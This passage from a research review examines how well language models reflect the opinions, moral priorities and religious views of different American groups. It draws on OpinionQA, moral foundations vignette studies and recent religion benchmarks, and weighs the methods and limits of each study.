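The party gap depends heavily on the order of the answer options. The next table shows the score for Democrats minus the score for Republicans, both with Pew's order and with the options shuffled. A positive number means the model was closer to Democrats.

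| Model | Type | Usual order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | base | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| davinci | base | +0.012 | −0.003 |
| j1-grande | base | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| j1-jumbo | base | +0.009 | −0.004 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | tuned | +0.019 | −0.011 |
| text-ada-001 | tuned | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| text-davinci-001 | tuned | +0.011 | +0.034 |
| text-davinci-002 | tuned | +0.020 | +0.044 |
| text-davinci-003 | tuned | +0.039 | +0.047 |

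When the answer options are in their usual order, the results are muddled, with some base models leaning towards Democrats and AI21's tuned model leaning that way more than text-davinci-001. After shuffling, all four base models are equally close to both parties or very slightly closer to Republicans, as are AI21's tuned model and the small text-ada-001. Only OpenAI's three large tuned models lean towards Democrats, and they do so more than before. Text-davinci-003's gaps by education, age, religious attendance and income also widen. A habit of choosing early or late options therefore can't have created text-davinci-003's lean, and seems to have hidden part of it. These results are also a reason not to generalise about tuning, because AI21's tuned model shows no lean towards Democrats after shuffling, although it too was trained to be more useful to people.

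### Groups that scored low with all the models

Santurkar and colleagues say that all the models poorly represented people over 65, Mormons, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. The evidence is stronger for some of these groups than for others.

People over 65 had the lowest or joint lowest score of the four age groups with eight of the nine models. The exception is text-davinci-003, whose scores for the age groups ranged only from 0.696 to 0.702. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, its gap between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 0.002 to 0.017. An age gap is therefore fairly regular, but it is never much more than 0.03. The researchers point out that OpenAI's published figures for its raters included almost nobody over 65, but this can't explain the gap in base models, which had no raters. Older people's more uniform answers probably explain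 part of the gap. Questions about jobs, debts and physical strength may explain more of it, since older people's circumstances differ from those of other age groups regardless of their values.

Widowed people are mostly old, so their low scores largely repeat the finding for older people. With text-davinci-003 they scored 0.694, compared with 0.699 for people who had never married.

The case for singling out Mormons is weaker. They scored 0.769 with davinci and 0.696 with text-davinci-003, higher than Orthodox Christians with both models and higher than Protestants with text-davinci-003. Small samples alone may explain some of the low scores for Mormons, Orthodox Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists. A religion with 1% of the population would have about 25 members in the smallest of these surveys and about 100 in the largest. With so few answers, chance variation moves the recorded distribution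 away from the group's real one, which on average lowers the agreement score.

Frequent attenders did score low with the tuned models from OpenAI. With the base models, people who never attend scored just as low.

### Telling the model which group to answer for

The researchers also tested persona prompting, which they call steering, on 22 of the groups and 500 questions on which groups often disagree. They described each group to the model in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, and as an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. For each question, they kept the version that brought the model closest to the group. This makes the results optimistic, because choosing the best version requires already knowing how the group answered.

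Even so, the gains were modest. Every model except ada generally moved closer to the group it was imitating, but scores rose by similar amounts across groups, so most of the differences between groups remained. After steering, text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 as a liberal and 0.748 as a conservative. Text-davinci-002 did better, with 0.824 and 0.798. It scored 0.817 as a Democrat and 0.812 as a Republican, so the researchers' conclusion that no disparity disappeared is slightly too strong for that pair.

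The base models were worse at imitating non-religious people than religious people. Davinci scored 0.863 when imitating a Protestant and 0.807 when imitating an atheist, whereas text-davinci-002 scored 0.818 and 0.817. These scores can't be compared with the default scores in the first table, because the 500 questions are more divisive than the full set.

Later work has not overturned the general result. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that in several newer studies, steering narrowed the gaps without closing them. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 newer models and found that they were worst at imitating religious and ideological groups.

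### Differences between topics

A model's answers can be closest to different groups on different subjects, and an average over 1,498 questions can hide this. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and found the group closest to each model on each topic. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the most liberal models overall, were closest to conservatives on religion. The tuned models' closeness to educated people varied less from topic to topic.

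This result bears most directly on moral questions, but it rests on only twelve questions, so a handful of answers could decide it. The sample question on religion asks whether it is good or bad for society that fewer Americans belong to an organised religion. A model could agree with conservatives that religion benefits society and still disagree with them about divorce or assisted dying. The paper also gives little detail about individual moral topics. It plots the results as dots, with colour showing the closest group and size showing the ratio between the highest and lowest scores, and the text names only religion as an exception. Scores for abortion and sexuality would be imprecise anyway, because those topics have only four and ten questions.

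The researchers measured each model's consistency as the share of topics on which its closest group was also its closest group overall, averaged over the traits. Ada had the highest share, at 0.622, while text-davinci-003 reached 0.575 and text-ada-001 only 0.388. The researchers describe the models' views as a patchwork, but the measure exaggerates the inconsistency when two groups are nearly tied. Text-davinci-002 had a similarity score of 0.766 with both college graduates and postgraduates, so a trivial difference on one topic decides which group counts as closest, and the model looks inconsistent even though its answers have barely changed.

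Other researchers have reached similar conclusions using different methods. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports that Ceron and colleagues found in 2024 that most models favoured particular policy positions, but found too little evidence of a consistent ideology across policy areas. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports a stronger claim by Boelaert and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the groups a model favours vary arbitrarily between models and topics. The OpinionQA results don't support a claim that strong, because the three large tuned models from OpenAI all leaned towards Democrats and liberals on average, which would be unlikely if the pattern were arbitrary. But the results do suggest caution in using a model's general leaning to predict its answer on a particular moral issue.

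### Whether the results hold for newer models

Only one rerun of the default-answer test appears to use a model from 2025 or 2026, and it covers only party and ideology. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) put 1,506 questions from the same 15 Pew surveys to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, as a baseline for fine-tuning experiments. They used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters and the same kind of score as Santurkar and colleagues.

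GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, a gap of 0.047, compared with 0.039 for text-davinci-003 with answer options in the usual order. It scored 0.717 with liberals and 0.660 with conservatives, a gap of 0.057, compared with 0.038 for text-davinci-003. The two studies used slightly different sets of questions and may have defined the ideological groups differently, which could explain the apparent increase. GPT-4.1 scored 0.688 with the public as a whole, close to text-davinci-003's 0.682 with shuffled options.

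Two of the 2023 findings therefore held for GPT-4.1. It was closer to Democrats and liberals than to Republicans and conservatives, and no closer to the public than its predecessor. Both results are based on the probabilities the model assigned to answer letters rather than on written replies, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a current model.

No one seems to have rerun the default test on newer models for age, education, religion or religious attendance. The nearest substitute is *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), which reports agreement by age and education for five newer models, including Claude 3.5 and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. With four of the five, people over 65 had the lowest score of any age group, and people without a high school education had the lowest score of any education group. With Claude 3.5, for example, the least educated scored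 88.8 out of 100 and people with some college education scored 93.7, while the age groups differed by only half a point. OpenAI's tuned models showed a similar pattern in 2023. But the study was designed to make models match groups more closely, so its scores are weaker evidence of how the models answer by default.

Most other recent papers use OpinionQA for something else. For instance, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) and *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) use it in experiments that train models. The dataset was originally meant for comparing models' default answers with the opinions of many groups, but few later papers have done this in the United States.

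### How often researchers compare groups at all

The neglect goes beyond OpinionQA. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on language models and demographic groups that had appeared online before December 2024, and recorded which groups each paper studied. Of these, 29% concluded that models represent people well, 34% that they partly do and 32% that they do not. The rest drew no conclusion.

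Among the papers with a yes answer, 30% compared no groups and reported only an overall result, which can't reveal a gap within a country. For example, in OpinionQA with shuffled answer options, ada had the best score of the nine models with the public as a whole, but its scores for the least and most educated Americans differed by 0.036.

Papers were also more likely to reach a favourable verdict if they did not define whom the model was supposed to represent. Of the 75 papers that defined no population, 45% concluded that models were representative, compared with 22% of the 54 that explicitly studied Americans and 11% of the nine that attempted to cover the whole world. However, Sen and colleagues also counted a paper as favourable if it proposed a way of reducing bias and found that it worked, which is weak evidence about models as people ordinarily use them. Without those papers, the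 share of favourable verdicts would presumably be lower.

Some of the disagreement arises because some studies test models' default answers and others use persona prompts. Sen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, which found that a model could represent Americans when the prompt described the person it should answer as. Santurkar and colleagues found that models' default answers reflected only certain groups of Americans, which doesn't necessarily conflict with Argyle and colleagues' finding.

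Researchers also study gender and race more than other traits, so there is less evidence about religion, age and education. The United States is the focus of 42% of the papers, either explicitly or through categories such as "Republican" that only make sense there.

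## Liberal and conservative moral priorities

The moral foundations scheme allows a narrower test than OpinionQA because it covers only moral concerns. If liberals put care and fairness first and conservatives weigh the foundations more evenly, a model's ratings of different kinds of wrongdoing should show whose priorities it shares. Two recent studies that used short descriptions of wrongdoing found a pattern that looks liberal. A third, which used a questionnaire and compared models directly with liberals and conservatives, found no consistent lean.

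### Ratings of 116 moral violations

The descriptions come from *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015). Each describes an act in one sentence, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers (fairness), an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty), or a family eating its dead pet dog (sanctity). American respondents rated how wrong each act was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and chose the main reason it was wrong. Clifford and colleagues kept only vignettes for which at least 60% of respondents chose the intended foundation. That left 116 moral violations, including some of liberty, and 16 breaches of custom, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

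Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, put the vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models). The prompt asked only how wrong the behaviour was and did not mention whose view to give. Kirgis sent each question separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and usually averaged ten replies. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, he instead used the probabilities of the three likeliest answers. He then compared each company's models with people, one foundation at a time:

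Δ(f, p) = (1/|Q|) × Σ [s(q, p) − h(q)]

Q is the set of vignettes for foundation f, s(q, p) is the rating company p's models gave vignette q, and h(q) is the average human rating. A positive Δ means the models judged violations of that foundation more harshly than people did.

The models ranked the kinds of moral violation in roughly the same order of seriousness as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The largest difference was on loyalty.

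Kirgis shows the sizes of these differences only in a chart. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, gives figures for six chatbots, each of which rated 90 of the same vignettes five times. The table shows how much more harshly each chatbot rated violations of care and fairness than violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The study has no human comparison, so the last row averages the human ratings that Clifford and colleagues published.

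| | Care and fairness minus loyalty, authority and sanctity |
|---|---|
| Claude | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 |
| Mistral | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 |
| Grok 3 | 0.53 |
| American respondents | 0.42 |

The models' gaps are between 0.1 and 0.5 points wider than the human gap, on a scale from 0 to 4. The standard error of each model's gap is 0.17, so for Grok, Gemini and Mistral the difference from the human gap could easily be due to chance. The human gap is also based on all the vignettes for these five foundations, and it might differ a little for the vignettes that Oliver and colleagues used.

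More than half of the average excess comes from leniency about loyalty. The six models rated loyalty violations 1.50 on average, compared with 1.99 for people, while their average for fairness (2.86) was almost the same as people's (2.80). On care, GPT-4 (2.52) and Gemini (2.31) were more lenient than people (2.79). These figures support Kirgis's finding about loyalty but not his finding that models are generally stricter about care.

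Clifford and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 to 40, from an online panel, and included equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, although Kirgis describes the human ratings as nationally representative. Only about 30 people rated each vignette in the first of their two studies, which produced the published ratings. The ratings are more than ten years old. If older Americans are stricter about loyalty or sanctity, the models are further from the whole public than Kirgis's study suggests.

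### Differences between companies and model sizes

Kirgis also used principal component analysis to place the models on a two-dimensional map, where models with similar ratings lie close together. Models from the same company tended to cluster. All of OpenAI's models except the old GPT-3.5 Turbo lay to one side of the others, and a model's position in that direction depended mainly on how much weight its ratings gave to loyalty. The models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average. The models' written explanations differed in a similar way. Those from xAI's models used less language about care and fairness than those from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's.

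Oliver and colleagues' results agree with this for xAI, whose Grok 3 had the narrowest gap, but not for DeepSeek, whose V3 had the second widest. They also found Claude even more lenient about loyalty (1.19) than GPT-4 (1.30). Kirgis had thought Anthropic's models might instead take fairness and loyalty more seriously, because Anthropic trains them on written principles. The ranking of the companies therefore seems less certain than the general pattern, and the ratings of some individual vignettes are even less certain. Gemini's ratings of the loyalty vignettes had a reliability of only 0.05 across the five rounds, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

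On Kirgis's map, almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller or earlier ones. They were more lenient about loyalty and authority and more severe about care, fairness and liberty. Kirgis considers this perhaps his most significant finding, but the evidence is thin. He read the pattern off the map without testing it statistically, and each company contributed between two and six models. Companies also trained newer models differently from older ones, so the map can't show that size or capability caused the change. According to the appendix, the map is based on 16 sets of responses to 100 questions, which doesn't match the 21 models and 116 vignettes in the main text.

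Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Abdulhai and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. The newest models in Kirgis's study, such as GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, are from the first half of 2025, so the study can't show whether the gap between models and people has kept growing since then.

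### From the average person to liberals and conservatives

Kirgis does not split his human ratings by party or ideology, so he relies on the 2009 study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek for the claim that liberals are more lenient about disloyalty than conservatives. A model's leniency about disloyalty brings it closer to liberals only if that claim is true. People in the study mostly rated general principles and considerations, so Kirgis has to assume that those who value loyalty in principle also judge particular disloyal acts more harshly.

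Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, tested this with 74 of Clifford and colleagues' vignettes, lightly edited. In February 2022 they showed pairs of vignettes to 2,375 Americans and 1,598 Britons and asked which act was worse. From these choices they estimated how serious each political group considered each act. Among Americans, the estimates for liberals and conservatives correlated at 0.91. The correlation was 0.82 between people who described themselves as strongly liberal and those who described themselves as strongly conservative, and 0.95 between Trump and Biden voters. When another 2,321 Americans compared items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in the same way, the correlation between liberals and conservatives was only 0.37.

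Kirgis's inference is best supported for loyalty. Conservatives judged disloyal acts more harshly than liberals did, by about as much as their questionnaire answers would suggest. The differences on care and authority were in the expected direction but weaker. Blumenau and Lauderdale found essentially no relationship between ideology and judgments about fairness or sanctity, though Clifford and colleagues had found a strong relationship for sanctity in a smaller sample. Neither the 2009 study nor Blumenau and Lauderdale's covered liberty, so a model's severity about coercion is not evidence that it leans towards liberals.

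People of every ideology also rated violations of loyalty and authority as less serious, on average, than violations of care, fairness and sanctity, so a model that ranks loyalty last has not reversed the conservative order. Claude and GPT-4 exaggerate a difference that conservatives also recognise. Without separate ratings from liberals and conservatives, it is impossible to tell whether the two models resemble the average liberal or are more extreme.

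These results probably make Americans look more united than they are. A comparison of two acts shows which one people consider worse, but not whether conservatives judge both more harshly than liberals do. Clifford and colleagues also avoided openly political content because they wanted to measure moral intuitions separately from political attitudes. Their vignettes therefore leave out abortion. A model could agree with both parties about cheating in exams but with only one about abortion.

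### A direct comparison

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers directly with those of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from the 2009 study. They asked the models to rate their agreement, on a six-point scale, with statements from that study, such as the claim that loyalty to one's group matters more than individual concerns. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an openly available model with few safety restrictions.

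The next table gives the models' average agreement minus each group's, when the prompt named no ideology. The four models' answers are pooled.

| Foundation | Models minus liberals | Models minus conservatives | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 | liberals |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 | liberals |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 | conservatives |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 | conservatives |
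| Sanctity | 1.70 | 0.65 | conservatives |

The models agreed with the statements for every moral foundation more than either liberals or conservatives did, and all ten differences are statistically significant. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models do not consistently lean liberal or conservative.

A model that agrees too readily with any statement would produce the same pattern. Because agreement always raises the score, such a model ends up closest to whichever group agrees more with each kind of statement, which is liberals on care and fairness and conservatives on the other three foundations. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation, as well as an effect of their prompt, and say further experiments would be needed to find out.

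Comparing the foundations with one another removes the effect of any tendency to agree that raises all the scores equally. On the figures in the table, the models' preference for care and fairness over the other three foundations was about 1.1 points weaker than the liberals' and 0.25 points stronger than the conservatives'. That puts the models about a fifth of the way from conservatives to liberals, the reverse of what the vignettes suggest. But the comparison doesn't fully correct for a tendency to agree, because a model that agreed strongly with everything would also weigh the five foundations evenly, which the theory treats as the mark of a conservative.

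When Smith-Vaniz and colleagues told the models to answer as liberals, the models' agreement with the statements about authority and sanctity fell by more than 1.5 points. This drop makes it less likely that the models would have agreed with whatever statement they were given, although they may still have agreed too readily when the prompt gave them no role. Telling them to answer as conservatives made a statistically significant difference only on fairness, so their default answers were close to how they portrayed conservatives.

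Another weakness of the study is its human data, which came from volunteers, more than twice as many of them liberal as conservative, and was collected at least 16 years before the comparison. Pooling the models' answers could also hide models that lean in opposite directions. The result is a good reason to doubt that language models in general have liberal moral priorities, but only weak evidence that they have conservative ones.

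### Wording and safety training as explanations

If vignettes and questionnaires give such different results, the scores may depend on the test's wording or on training meant to prevent harmful output, and may be weak evidence of moral priorities. Other research supports the first explanation. According to Oliver and colleagues, a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues found that models' scores on the questionnaire and the vignettes did not correlate. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes the same study as evidence of "moral hypocrisy", meaning a gap between a model's abstract principles and its concrete judgments.

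However, people also respond differently to the two kinds of test. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiments, politics made far more difference to which principles people endorsed than to which acts they considered worse. So an inconsistency between the two tests doesn't make either result meaningless. The vignettes are probably the better guide to how a model responds when a user asks about a particular situation.

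The vignette results are also less likely to be distorted by a tendency to give high ratings. That tendency would make a model harsher about everything, so it can't explain why models were more lenient than people about disloyalty but about as strict on fairness. The prompt is an unlikely explanation too, because both studies found the greatest leniency on loyalty even though Kirgis asked a plain question and Oliver and colleagues first told the models that they were taking part in a study of ethical decision-making.

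The content of the loyalty vignettes is a more serious problem. Clifford and colleagues defined loyalty more narrowly than most researchers do, and looked for public acts that could damage a group's reputation. In half of the 16 vignettes, the offence is something a person says. For instance, a mayor says that the neighbouring town is much better, and a class president says on television that a rival college is the better school. Kirgis suggests that such cases set loyalty against honesty, which companies train into their models. Six of the 16 also concern loyalty to the United States, and a model trained for users all over the world may give that less weight.

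If either explanation is right, the models might be no more lenient than people about someone who abandons a friend in trouble. One way to test the honesty explanation is to compare the vignettes about frank remarks with the others, such as one about a man who leaves his family's business to work for its main competitor.

The sanctity vignettes are also narrow. All of them involve physical disgust, and Clifford and colleagues deliberately left out the desecration of sacred objects, so the vignettes don't test how a model would judge an insult to someone's religion. Safety training could directly affect some of the ratings. One vignette describes a gay man who offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink, and a model trained not to disparage gay people might therefore rate it leniently. But the sanctity averages that Oliver and colleagues report for four of their models show little leniency,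 ranging from 2.36 to 2.92, compared with 2.81 for people.

The models' reasons may differ from people's even when their ratings don't. Oliver and colleagues asked the models to justify each rating in one sentence and used a computer program to sort the justifications by foundation. The program recognised the intended foundation in 82% of the justifications for care and fairness, but in only 46% for loyalty and 32% for sanctity. The models may therefore have condemned many degrading acts for reasons other than their impurity. But the paper also gives rates above 88% for every foundation and doesn't convincingly explain the discrepancy. When the researchers asked the models to sum up the political ideology behind their justifications, 21 of the 30 answers were "progressive". These answers are weaker evidence than the ratings, since the models may only have been repeating a common description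 of chatbots.

Kirgis's results give some evidence that safety training affects the scores. The theory predicts that models that are strict about care will also be strict about fairness, but the two were not strongly related. Instead, models that were strict about care tended to be strict about authority and sanctity. Kirgis thinks this is probably because every company tries to prevent toxic output, whatever its models' other values. A high care score may therefore partly reflect caution about toxic output.

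The differences from people still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it was wrong to mock his employer in front of a competitor gets a lenient answer whether the cause is honesty training or a low regard for loyalty. The cause matters more for predicting the model's answers to untested cases. If honesty training is responsible, the model should be lenient about frank criticism of one's own group but not about secretly betraying it.

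## Religious belief and practice

A model can fit religious people badly by reaching a different verdict from theirs, by giving reasons that leave religion out, or by treating some faiths better than others. These faults don't always occur together. A model could agree with a devout Catholic that adultery is wrong but give broken trust as the only reason. Another could discuss religion at length and still favor one church over another.

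Most studies measure only one of these faults. OpinionQA and the moral foundations tests compare verdicts; Kirgis, for example, found models more lenient than people about violations of sanctity and authority. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) measures omission by counting how often models mention religion at all. A companion paper from May 2026, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues), measures unequal treatment by comparing the advice models give about joining and leaving different religions. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) scores advice against the teachings of eight traditions, which tests verdicts and reasons together and also allows comparisons between faiths.

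### How often models mention religion

Wingate and colleagues looked for everyday ethical questions where religion might be relevant but isn't mentioned, such as whether friends may lie to each other or how to save a marriage after infidelity. They took 205 questions from WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT, and 138 from universities and religious sources. They then asked 1,125 American adults to rate ten questions each on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). This produced 11,250 ratings, about 33 per question.

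The final test, the AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark, contains the 150 questions on which people's expectations and models' answers differed most. The researchers asked 27 models each question once, without prior instructions. They used one of the 27, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge whether each answer, including its own, referred to religion. A passing mention was enough for full credit. Some accounts give a smaller number of models, such as the 14 in Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026). Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the benchmark's published results include 14 models.

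On average, the models mentioned religion in 8.4% of their answers. Axios gives percentages for three groups of questions:

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The average human rating across all 343 questions was about 3, which meant "maybe", so the human percentages depend a good deal on how one counts that answer. Baylor University's statement that most people expect religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions is stronger than that average supports.

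Wingate and colleagues also claim that models mention religion more often in response to abstract questions about death or truth than to practical troubles such as grief, marriage and addiction. But grief is among the topics with the most mentions of religion in one part of their paper and among those with the fewest in another. In Axios's figures, it has more mentions than marriage or addiction. The paper seems to use two different sets of categories, which may explain the inconsistency, but the claim about grief is still unreliable.

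Most models mentioned religion in roughly 10% of answers or less. Grok 4.20, from xAI, mentioned it noticeably more often. Wingate and colleagues suggest that xAI may have trained it on posts from the social network X, where people often argue about religion, but they didn't test this. The models also didn't reliably mention religion on the questions where people most expected it. Across the 343 questions, the correlation between human and model ratings was only 0.257. BYU Magazine's *Gerrit W. Gong Announces AI Group to Address Religious Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the lowest correlation of the models tested.

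People who were more religious expected religion in an answer more often, although even non-religious people gave moderate ratings. The survey also covered party and ideology, the latter on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, but the paper reports no results for either. It is therefore unknown whether conservatives expect more religious content than equally religious liberals.

### How the questions and the survey affect the gap

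Wingate and colleagues kept the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch, and so selected questions on which models rarely mention religion. This makes the gap look larger than it would be for ordinary ethical questions. Models probably mention religion at a rate higher than 8.4% across all 343 questions. Still, the 150 make up 44% of the pool, so the rarity of religion in models' answers to them is a substantial omission.

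The researchers had earlier used a language model to filter questions from WildChat, instructing it to keep only those to which a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. Americans who rated the remaining questions answered "maybe" on average, which is a modest level of expectation for questions selected this way.

The survey's wording may have raised even that level. It introduced the items as "ethical, moral or religious questions" that might come up between two ordinary people, which made respondents think of religion before they began. It also described a conversation between people, who often know something about each other's beliefs. And it asked what respondents would expect to hear, which can differ from what they would like to hear. For the item "How old is the universe?", the human score for expecting religion in the answer was 0.65 on a scale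 from 0 to 1. Some of those people presumably expected to hear about creation without thinking that a good answer required it.

Counting mentions is also a crude measure of how well an answer serves a believer. Slides from June 2026 by CEFE-AI (2026), the research consortium behind the benchmark, show a long answer about happiness that received full marks because it referred to Buddhism. The reference was a single clause and would do little to help a Baptist who wanted to know what her faith teaches about happiness. The judge also missed at least one mention. The paper gives an answer about regretting past mistakes as an example of one without any religious content, although the answer suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor".

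The people who rated the questions were paid participants in a panel run by the survey company Verasight. Their average age was 50, 22% were Catholic and 18% described their religion as "nothing in particular". Wingate and colleagues call the survey nationally representative. It took place in May 2026, the month they released the paper.

Most of the researchers work at Brigham Young University, and the others are at Baylor, Notre Dame, Yeshiva and the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped fund the work. Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) identifies Brigham Young as Latter-day Saint, Baylor as Baptist and Notre Dame as Catholic, while Yeshiva is a Jewish university. According to Church News' *Do AI models omit religion?* (2026), Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, announced the consortium and later introduced its findings.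 The consortium says it isn't trying to convert anyone, but it suggests in its slides that AI could "amplify the good in religion" and support people in their religious identity.

The researchers therefore have a stake in the result, which may have influenced which questions they thought religion should help to answer. Of the 150 questions, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, more than from all the other religious contributors combined. This stake doesn't by itself make their figures wrong, and they describe openly how they selected the questions. Peer review might address some of these problems, but Brown (2026) points out in *Is AI really neutral about religion?* that neither this paper nor the one on conversion had been peer reviewed by September 2026.

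### Advice about changing religion

Israelsen and colleagues tested whether models treat faiths equally. They told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, then asked each model for its thoughts. They covered every ordered pair of 14 religious and non-religious identities, so they could compare, for instance, a move from Hinduism to Catholicism with the reverse. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

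On average across the models, answers favoured joining over leaving for Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and leaving over joining for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The results for atheism and agnosticism are evidence against a general preference for unbelief, although the models were fairly supportive of people moving in either direction. Buddhism was even on average only because some models strongly favoured joining and others strongly favoured leaving. Grok 4.20 had the largest gap between joining and leaving.

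Israelsen and colleagues decline to call these differences bias. Some religions don't seek converts, and some demand much more of their members, so a careful adviser might reasonably respond differently to them. The test is still useful because it shows that models respond differently to different religions. A Catholic and a Jehovah's Witness who both attend weekly services may get very different responses, and a single score for "religious Americans" would hide this.

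Earlier studies found unequal treatment of other kinds. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which GPT-3 completed 66% of prompts about Muslims with references to violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions. In their own data, the two Muslim groups were close to even. The two studies' tasks are too different to show how much has changed. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models still often presented Islam in negative contexts and Hinduism in positive ones.

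### Whether leaving religion out is neutral

A chatbot usually has no information about whether a user believes in God, so leaving religion out is arguably the neutral choice. Believers can mention their faith and ask for advice based on it. A non-believer who has just lost a parent might find a suggestion to pray intrusive. A model that brought up religion would also have to choose which one to mention, and the conversion study gives little reason to trust it to be even-handed. Grok 4.20, which mentioned religion unusually often, also treated faiths the most unequally.

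Models also make mistakes about religion. Kadous and Olsen's *JaleesBench* (2026), an earlier test of advice to Sunni Muslims, cites a benchmark of Islamic law on which the best model was right only 68% of the time and made things up 21% of the time. Someone who gets a confident but mistaken ruling from a chatbot may be less likely to ask an imam than someone who gets no religious guidance from it.

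Wingate and colleagues reply that secular advice isn't necessarily neutral. In informal tests, they noticed that models often suggest talking to a friend, teacher or coach but rarely to a pastor, priest or imam, and that they suggest meditation but not prayer. Any list of people who might help is already selective, and adding clergy to it wouldn't commit the user to anything. This is a good reply for advice about finding support, but it is less convincing for a question about the age of the universe, where an answer that omits creation stories is simply accurate.

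FaithfulBench offers some evidence that leaving religion out changes the advice itself, which would weaken the objection further. Kadous and colleagues wrote 555 dilemmas based on texts from seven religious traditions and, for comparison, secular philosophy. In a typical dilemma, a user asks for help with a decision on which their tradition has a definite teaching, such as whether a vow still binds them. Two models scored the advice from -1 (it went against the tradition) to +1 (a wise adviser from the tradition would endorse it).

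When the user's faith was unstated, the average scores for different traditions differed by up to 0.55, and two were negative, including Sunni Islam's. Kadous and colleagues describe the models' usual approach as a "secular therapeutic default", in which they treat religious rulings as options and guilt as a feeling to get rid of. One line saying that the user was a practising Muslim raised the score for Sunni Islam by half a point, so the models were evidently able to give more faithful advice but didn't do so by default.

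However, Kadous and colleagues calculated these scores after the user had argued for the answer they wanted, so a low score may partly reflect a model's readiness to give in, not only its default answer. In one dilemma, a Catholic must decide whether to consent to assisted dying for a father with terminal cancer. GPT-5.6 Terra, told that the user was a practising Catholic, first gave advice that the judge scored +1. When the user asked it to set the faith aside and speak to them only as the person making the medical decision, it did so, and its score fell to -1.

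It is debatable whether that was a failure. The user had asked for a secular view, and a model that refused to give one would have held them to a religion they had asked it to set aside. Kadous and colleagues treat the request, as a priest might, as a temptation that good advice should resist. Someone who thinks adults should decide how much weight their religion deserves would score the conversation differently.

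FaithfulBench also compares models with religious texts, and believers often disagree with those texts. In the Pew survey described in the first section, only 46% of American Christians called doctor-assisted dying morally wrong. A model that told a Christian it was acceptable could fail this benchmark and still contradict fewer than half of American Christians. A low score therefore means that a model departs from official teaching, but it probably departs less from the average member's views.

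A language model drafted the dilemmas under the direction of people responsible for each tradition. Outside experts reviewed only the material for Sunni Islam, Judaism and Catholicism. Some of the researchers come from faith organisations, so, as with the consortium, the people who set the standard care about the outcome.

The neutrality objection seems right about some questions but not others. A believer who asks how to get over a heartbreak loses little from a secular answer, and can easily add what their faith teaches. But if they ask whether to break a vow, a secular answer is not neutral, because it treats as open a question that their tradition may consider settled. A religious default would be no fairer, since it would suit non-religious users badly. Wingate and colleagues suggest that a model could ask whether the user wants a religious perspective, or mention one as a possibility.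 Neither would inconvenience a non-believer much.

Chatbots built for a single faith avoid the problem of silence, but someone has to decide which texts and authorities count. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion whom Brown interviewed, asks whether a group that trains a model to represent a religion also shapes how the model's users understand that religion.

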